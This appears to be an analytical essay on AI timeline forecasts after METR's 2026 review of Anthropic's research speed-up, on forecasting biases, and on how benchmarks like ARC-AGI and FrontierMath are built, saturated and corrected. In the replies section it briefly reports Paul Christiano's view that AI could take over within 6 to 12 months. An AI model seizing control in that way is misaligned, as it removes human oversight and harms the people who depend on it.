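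Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were by then dissatisfied with time horizons as a basis. They could not say which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate:

*U*(*t*) = 1 + (*U*₀ − 1) · 2^(*t*/*d*)

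Kokotajlo entered an uplift of 2 for August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, half a year after his overall median.

Nobody has a reliable figure for *U*₀. METR (2026) estimated from a trial that AI cut the working time of experienced open-source developers by 18% in one group and 4% in another, which implies uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true figure could be much higher, since the developers who gain most from AI tend to avoid experiments in which they may have to work without it. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder to about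 May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their report of November 5 at length. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

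METR's main estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's factor is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

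METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but this attribution is much less certain than the speed-up itself. METR heard that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet replace them, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

Staff estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that the company progresses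 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

The report omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, which is an unusual weakness in such an influential document. Anthropic removed it under its right to withhold non-public information. METR could state its conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material, but readers have to trust its judgement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

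Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in appearing to move fast. But METR reached its own conclusions and takes no payment for such work. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One would not expect that from a company exaggerating its speed for investors.

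METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again just before the investigation ended.

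### The revision of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecast dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It inferred that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Taking 80% of the index's 90% increase in speed gives a 72% increase, which is roughly the same figure. The same calculation on METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives a range of 1.24 to 2.6.

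In their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance that AI would speed up research by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They also calculated that such a speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though in August they had judged progress to be slower than in that scenario. The two statements are compatible because the August grade covered several measures of progress, while the later comparison covered only how much AI accelerates research.

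All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
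|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Growth of uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

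The earliest date deserves the least trust. The authors produced it by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, so the surviving runs come from its extreme end, where AI's effect on its own development is strongest. This procedure works if the model is sound and events were merely unusual, but if the model was wrong, its extreme runs are no better than the others. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

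The other methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and two use the judgements of its staff or its own ratings of automation. Anything unusual about the company would therefore shift several of the forecast dates at once.

### Replies to the new dates

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. But he also thinks forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, because the AI companies had been describing a similar acceleration. He asks whether a few points on one graph really change people's views so much.

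Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went further than the AI Futures Project. According to thezvi, he expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until safety and security have improved. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

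In September 2026, before METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat even as benchmark scores rose. METR's estimate doesn't answer his argument, because it concerns well-specified tasks. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress. METR saw nothing at Anthropic that points to such a slowdown in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident about this.

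### Responsive or too sensitive?

If forecasters make full use of what they know, nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Forecasters who overreact tend to move their predicted dates too far and then back, while those who react too slowly revise repeatedly in the same direction.

The AI Futures forecasts show some of both habits. In December 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier three times. In December they had also lowered their estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress, and METR's report suggests they should have raised it. The three later revisions fit thezvi's criticism that they moved too slowly, but four revisions are too few to establish either habit.

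The direction of the November revision is well supported, since a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model should change the forecasters' minds if the measurement is sound. The size of the revision is harder to defend, because Lifland moved his median by about three years mostly on the basis of one estimate, which has a range of 1.3 to 3 and relies mostly on hidden evidence. Small differences in a growth rate become large differences in a date, so a forecast of this kind should have a wide range even when its median is early.

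The new forecasts can be checked soon. They all assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If nobody does, and no AI can replace human researchers by the end of 2027, the forecasts were too early. But Lifland and colleagues are calling for a slowdown, and if the companies agree to one, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

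## Why forecasts of AI progress miss

A forecaster who knows a benchmark's current score still has to estimate how fast it will rise. Many people think about this in percentage points, which makes a rise from 2% to 10% look small and a rise from 38% to 77% look enormous, even though the same amount of progress can produce both.

### Reading percentages on a straight line

The *log-odds* of a score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, or ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and have no upper or lower limit.

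Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark rises from 2% to 10% in a year. Its log-odds rise by 1.69, from −3.89 to −2.20. If the log-odds rise by the same amount in each of the next two years, they reach −0.50 and then 1.19, which correspond to scores of about 38% and 77%. Extending the scores in a straight line instead adds eight points a year and gives only 18% and 26%.

Equal steps in log-odds make sense if AI improves steadily and the questions vary in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the score as

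score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

As a model's capability increases, its benchmark score follows an S-curve, rising slowly while most questions are too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again once few questions are left to solve. The log-odds of the score are *α*(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. Equal gains in capability therefore raise the log-odds by equal amounts.

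*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why benchmark scores also follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the scores follow an S-curve over time.

Todd says his own forecasts were too low partly because of straight-line thinking. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. (In log-odds, the matching rise is from 10% to about 18.5%.) This is one forecaster's account, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was.

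The log-odds method has a mixed record on real scores. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise by nine months gives 70% on a straight line and 91% in log-odds. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, on a corrected set of problems. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% in December 2024. Starting from 24%, the straight line gives 53% and log-odds gives 55%, so most of the log-odds method's apparent success depends on counting o3's jump as part of 2025.

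On the MATH benchmark, extrapolating scores in log-odds was less accurate than extrapolating them in a straight line. Extending the rise up to June 2022 gives a June 2023 forecast of 89% in log-odds and 85% in a straight line, but the actual score was 69.6%. After a large jump, both methods predict more jumps like it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested S-curve forecasts more systematically. In a set of 38 models, they used the older ones to predict the scores of the newer ones. When they predicted scores directly from release dates, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points. It fell to 9.5 points when they first predicted each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and then used an S-curve to convert the rating into a score.

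They then used the second method to forecast scores for January 2026. The table compares their forecasts with those from the AI Digest survey, using results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | S-curve forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

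The S-curve did slightly better than the survey on two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues had data only from models in a simple setup. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

### When the S-curve fails

An ordinary S-curve rises towards 100%, but faulty benchmark questions can make that score unreachable. *MMGist* (2026) calls questions "pseudo-hard" when models get them wrong because the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. It cites an average labelling error rate of 3.3% across ten major benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such errors spread when people build new benchmarks from old ones.

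If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions in the invented benchmark, a perfect model scores about 90%. An S-curve with that ceiling forecasts 37%, 71% and 86% for the next three years, compared with 38%, 77% and 95% without it, so the gap grows from one percentage point in the first year to nine in the third. Forecasters sometimes forget such limits. In the AI Digest survey, some predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

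The last questions may also be much harder than the rest. Some of the survey's participants expected SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% because scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the curve. But all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single system would have had to solve slightly more problems than all those models had together.

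Researchers have also tried other curves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared the ordinary S-curve with a straight line and with the Gompertz curve, whose upper and lower halves have different shapes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tried lopsided S-curves on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The choice of curve matters most early on, when a few low scores may fit several curves that later diverge widely.

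### Experiments on exponential growth

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by a constant factor, which is called exponential-growth bias. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found this bias even among highly educated participants who knew about exponential growth. The bias was much smaller in the group given doubling times than in the group given growth rates.

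Participants were even worse at judging how much difference slower growth makes. For example, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but one that doubles every eight months grows only eightfold.

Simple help can reduce the bias. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes three online experiments that Lammers and colleagues ran in the United States in March 2020. The researchers told people how many Covid infections there were and how quickly the number was doubling, then asked them to estimate later numbers. People treated the growth as roughly linear, but did better when the researchers led them through the calculation in small steps.

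None of these experiments involved AI, where forecasters must also estimate the growth rate. The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too low mainly because participants expected slower growth, and better arithmetic would not have corrected that.

The evidence that feedback improves AI forecasts is weaker. After studying the misses of 2022, Steinhardt made forecasts for 2023 that were fairly close. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. Neither case has a comparison group without feedback, so luck or an easier year could also explain the improvement.

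### Choosing between an old slope and a new one

In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

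Her first forecast, 24 hours, lay between the trends known at the time. Over the 13 months from the release of the five-hour model to the end of 2026, the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives about 19 hours, and the 143-day doubling time of the 2024 models gives about 35. METR published its 89-day estimate, which gives about 115 hours, after she made her forecast. The forecast may never be properly scored, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

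Todd made a similar choice in early 2025, when he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the slow and fast trends, but the fast trend continued.

Splitting the difference between the slow and fast trends was reasonable beforehand. Suppose the score will be 40% if the slow trend holds and 60% if the fast one does, and both seem equally likely. A forecast of 50% will be ten points off either way, for a squared error of 100. Choosing one trend gives a squared error of zero half the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average, so the middle forecast has the lower expected squared error. But if the fast trend holds, everyone who chose the middle will be too low, which can look like a shared prejudice against AI.

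The evidence for the fast trend was also thin at first. A few unusually good models can make progress look faster for a while, and a slowdown remained a serious possibility into 2026. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed. The paper showed that the same data could support very different forecasts, though it didn't predict a slowdown at a particular time. The record 80% horizon then roughly doubled by May, which counts against an early slowdown.

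A forecaster who can't choose between two trends can publish both, with a probability for each. A single median doesn't show that the forecaster sees two likely outcomes and thinks the value between them is less likely than either.

### Preferring no change

Expecting things to stay as they are works well for many political questions. *Long range subjective probability* studied forecasts about national borders and about which countries have nuclear weapons, both of which rarely change. If 5% of the possible changes happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance has an average Brier penalty of 0.05. If half of them happen, the same forecasts have an average penalty of 0.45, while forecasting 50% every time would give 0.25.

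This may be why superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were less accurate than experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology. However, the superforecasters also knew less about machine learning than the experts did, and the results don't distinguish the effect of that from the effect of a general tendency to predict no change.

Forecasters who expect rapid growth can also predict too low a score because they start from an outdated figure. The AI Digest survey first listed 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and its organisers added o3's 71.7% several weeks later. Epoch AI found that some participants with lower forecasts had apparently reasoned from the 55% figure.

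Another mistake is to consider only the hardest way for an event to happen. Many participants in the same survey thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because they doubted that a model could help experts develop a truly new threat. But the level could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks this happened.

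### Counting related questions as separate evidence

Suppose a forecaster answers *n* questions, each error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

σ²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

If the errors are independent, the correlation *ρ* is zero and the variance falls to σ²/*n*. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.85σ², so the four questions are equivalent to only 1/0.85, or about 1.2, independent ones. Even a thousand such questions would be equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent ones.

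Scores on different benchmarks are closely related. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single common factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores between models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors worked best for predicting a model's missing benchmark scores from its existing ones.

Forecast errors on different benchmarks may be less closely related than the scores themselves. In 2025 the same group of forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench. The 0.8 is therefore only an illustration, and the 80% is not an estimate of it.

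Averaging a panel's forecasts helps little when its members make similar errors, as they may if they have all read the same papers and extrapolated the same trend. If the errors of 300 forecasters have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their average is hardly more accurate than a single typical forecast.

### Benchmarks as targets

Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to improve their scores on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first in its model announcements, and that some people work on raising scores on it as their job. Sarma and colleagues add that test questions sometimes end up in training data and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

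This supports the objection that developers may have improved test scores more than general ability, in which case the size of the forecasters' underestimates overstates real progress. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about LiveCodeBench Pro gives another reason for caution. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had each solved one of the 15 hard problems, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was four more than any of them but only two more than their combined total.

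Developers' targeting of benchmarks explains only part of why results have beaten forecasts. SWE-bench Verified was an obvious target, but its result was below the median forecast. Many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, but its result was 20 points above the forecast. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so developers can prepare for its style but can't train on its answers. AI companies' revenue, which isn't a benchmark score, also grew much faster than forecast.

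If a benchmark score rises because developers worked to raise it, a forecast that was too low is still wrong, because forecasters could have expected developers to do this. But underestimating the score by 20 points does not show that forecasters underestimated AI's usefulness in ordinary work by a similar amount.

### Forecasting capability and forecasting use

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have not been consistently too low. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. Participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about technology, and some with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract far more attention than they did.

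The forecasts of GDP and employment are weaker evidence of skill than they might seem, because someone who assumed no change would also have been right. Other forecasts may come true for reasons unrelated to AI. The median LEAP expert expects people with up to a year of experience to remain at about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists attribute the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, and if the share stays at 7%, we still won't know which group was right.

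AI can improve greatly before economic statistics show much effect, because its contribution also depends on how widely people use it. Generative AI assisted 5.7% of US work hours in 2025. Assuming it saved a fifth of the time in those hours, the total saving would be about 1.1% of all work hours. For the effect to be much larger, more people would have to use AI for more of their work and spend less time checking the results.

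The parts of a job that AI can't do also limit how much it can raise output. If AI did half the work in a job instantly, the worker could at most double their output, because the other half would take as long as before. Benchmarks tend to cover the parts that are easiest to specify and check. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give clear feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once.

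Revenue is the main exception to AI's slow economic effects. Even *AI 2027* forecast revenue of only $38 billion a year for the leading company by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But in 2025, revenue grew far faster than the share of work hours in which people used AI. One possible reason is that existing users paid for much more AI work per hour.

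Forecasters also disagree about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI wants researchers to collect more data on AI's real-world effects, partly because forecasters had so little to extrapolate from.

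## How benchmarks are used to find what AI cannot yet do

How informative a benchmark score is depends on how the builders chose the questions. Testing a claim such as "AI can't reason" requires choosing tasks that need reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam, the ARC-AGI series and FrontierMath chose their tasks in very different ways, so a low score means something different on each.

### Questions that models fail

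The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives this as the reason for building a harder test. The exam has 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each with a short, checkable answer. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI.

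The builders tested each proposed question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They rejected a short-answer question if any model got it right. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 went on to human reviewers.

The low scores at launch were therefore a result of the selection. The builders had found thousands of questions that the models of late 2024 got wrong, but those questions didn't necessarily have anything deeper in common and wouldn't necessarily stay hard for long. DeepSeek-R1, released the same month as the test, answered 8.6% of the text-only questions correctly. By April 1, 2025, the best score on them was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*.

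Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can also raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have this fault, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps only 190 of those. But it keeps all 50 faulty questions if no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

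Human reviewers then have to catch these, but they missed some. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. According to Wikipedia's article on the test, its team partly confirmed this and later launched a version that it updates regularly.

### Puzzles that people can solve

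The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be fairly easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, includes only tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the series. The foundation tested more than 400 people in person in San Diego, according to notes published by AI Engineer on a talk by its president, Greg Kamradt. The often-quoted human score of 100% means that each task was solved by someone, but a typical person would not solve them all.

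This method avoids the main weakness of Humanity's Last Exam, because a puzzle with a wrong answer key would fail the human test. It also shows that people have the missing ability without special training. But the builders look only for tasks on which people beat machines and ignore the many on which machines win. A low ARC score is therefore evidence of a particular gap but can't show that AI is less capable than people overall.

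### Problems that need expertise

Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into tiers by the expertise a person would need to solve them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

The model can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns the answer and gets one point or none. Nobody grades the reasoning. This makes scoring easy and objective, but it restricts the test to problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas much of mathematics consists of proofs. A model can also sometimes find the right number by experiment without being able to show why it is right.

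FrontierMath's tiers measure difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for AI. A problem can take a mathematician days because it draws on an unfamiliar field, while a model has already trained on that field's literature. In September 2026 the best score on Tier 4 was 98%, compared with the 94% that Todd gives for the main set. Leftover errors could explain such a small gap, but if the tiers ordered problems by difficulty for AI, the Tier 4 score should have been lower.

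### How quickly the scores rose

| Benchmark | Launch score | Latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | below 10% (March 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% (March 2026) | 81.2% (December 2026) | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6%, text only (January 2025) | 55.5% (August 2026) | 19 |

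The scores at the two ends of each row are not strictly comparable. For Tier 4, the launch score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and is for the original 50 problems, while the 98% is OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the corrected Tier 4 problems private, so 98% probably means the model solved 40 of those 41.

ARC Prize released its latest results on December 4, 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both ARC scores in the table. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms that the ARC-AGI-2 score belongs to a system the researcher Yi-Chia Chen built for ARC Prize's yearly contest. The system ran on openly available AI without internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a commercial model, achieved the ARC-AGI-3 score.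 The launch score is the one ARC Prize (2026) announced for the leading models in March.

Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the latest figure for the benchmark of the same name, from the company's independent tests. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, used another Claude model as a fallback.

### When the questions are wrong

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. After human review, the share was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7.

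The corrections raised every model's score and left the ranking of models broadly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The faulty problems had therefore made AI look weaker at mathematics than it was. They distorted comparisons between models less, because every model that solves a problem correctly loses the same point when the answer key is wrong.

A smaller correction in January shows two ways this happens. For one Tier 4 problem, the mistake was in the grading program, so Epoch AI only had to regrade the old answers, and it found that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. For another, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI fixed it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two solved the new version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

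OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best result at the end of 2025.

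Faulty questions matter more as scores rise. If 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, those 50 make up a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. At that point, someone who studies the unsolved questions to find out what AI can't do is looking largely at the test-writers' mistakes.

### When the model has seen the questions

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training. A model that remembers a solution gets credit without having the skill, which raises scores, whereas wrong answer keys lower them. The two errors can offset each other, and the total score won't show either one.

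Most benchmark builders now keep some questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for checking whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones, according to Scale Labs. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* also describes removing questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, after checking by hand that the answers were easy to find online. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden tasks and has set up an independent academic panel to audit the process.

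FrontierMath is unusual because OpenAI paid for it. At one stage OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the held-back ones. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the rest. Eight successes are too few to prove much, but a higher success rate on the held-back problems is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had.

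Keeping benchmark questions secret doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, warn of new kinds. A company can train a model on thousands of puzzles in the same style, and the model may then do well on hidden puzzles without being good at unfamiliar tasks in general. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions, which may be one reason why so many errors in FrontierMath went unnoticed until 2026.

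### When the surrounding software changes

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software around it and 99.9% with another.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover through trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. A program called a *harness* shows the model the current state of the game and passes its moves back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window.

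GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the Adapter than in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for six levels of reasoning effort, which range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Adapter. Even the lowest Adapter score, with reasoning set to "none", is 34 percentage points above the best Standard score. On the games that Astra solved under both conditions, the Adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

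OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before. In July its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the setup caused the low score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol solved all six levels when it retained its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

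Which score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every company gets the same minimal tools. The Adapter is closer to what customers can use, and probably closer to the human test, because people remember what they were thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it believes a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

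Comparing scores from different harnesses gives badly wrong conclusions. Many news reports, including the technology site TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large for two months. The gap between the harnesses remained in the December results, where GPT-6.2 Astra got 100% with the Adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 97.5% with it and 49.8% without.

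### What a saturated test leaves behind

When AI can answer nearly every question on a test, the test's builders learn that AI has whatever ability the questions required. It's often hard to say exactly which ability that was, so it helps if they wrote down beforehand what a high score would mean. Scale Labs stated in advance that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions about current science, but not by itself the ability to do independent research.

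Some tests reach this point when models match people. OSWorld, a 2024 paper that introduced a test of everyday computer tasks, reported that people completed 72% of them and the best model 12%. AI reached the human level by the end of 2025, though on a largely changed set of tasks. OpenAI now reports results on a successor, OSWorld 2.0.

ARC-AGI is a clear example of builders revising a test because of how AI beat it. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. He argued that with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. AI did poorly on it for five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power.

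Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, which earlier language models could hardly do. But he didn't call it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The first version of the benchmark also had faults unrelated to o3. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), he and his co-authors explain that brute-force search programs had together solved about half of the private tasks in 2020. Successive contests had also reused the same 100 private tasks, so every published score revealed a little about them.

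The second version kept the grids but used puzzles that resist brute-force search, for example by combining several rules. In its first contest, in 2025, the best of 1,455 teams reached 24%. Chollet and colleagues name the *refinement loop* as the main advance of that year, in which a system writes a candidate program for a puzzle, checks it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. A year later, four teams passed 85%.

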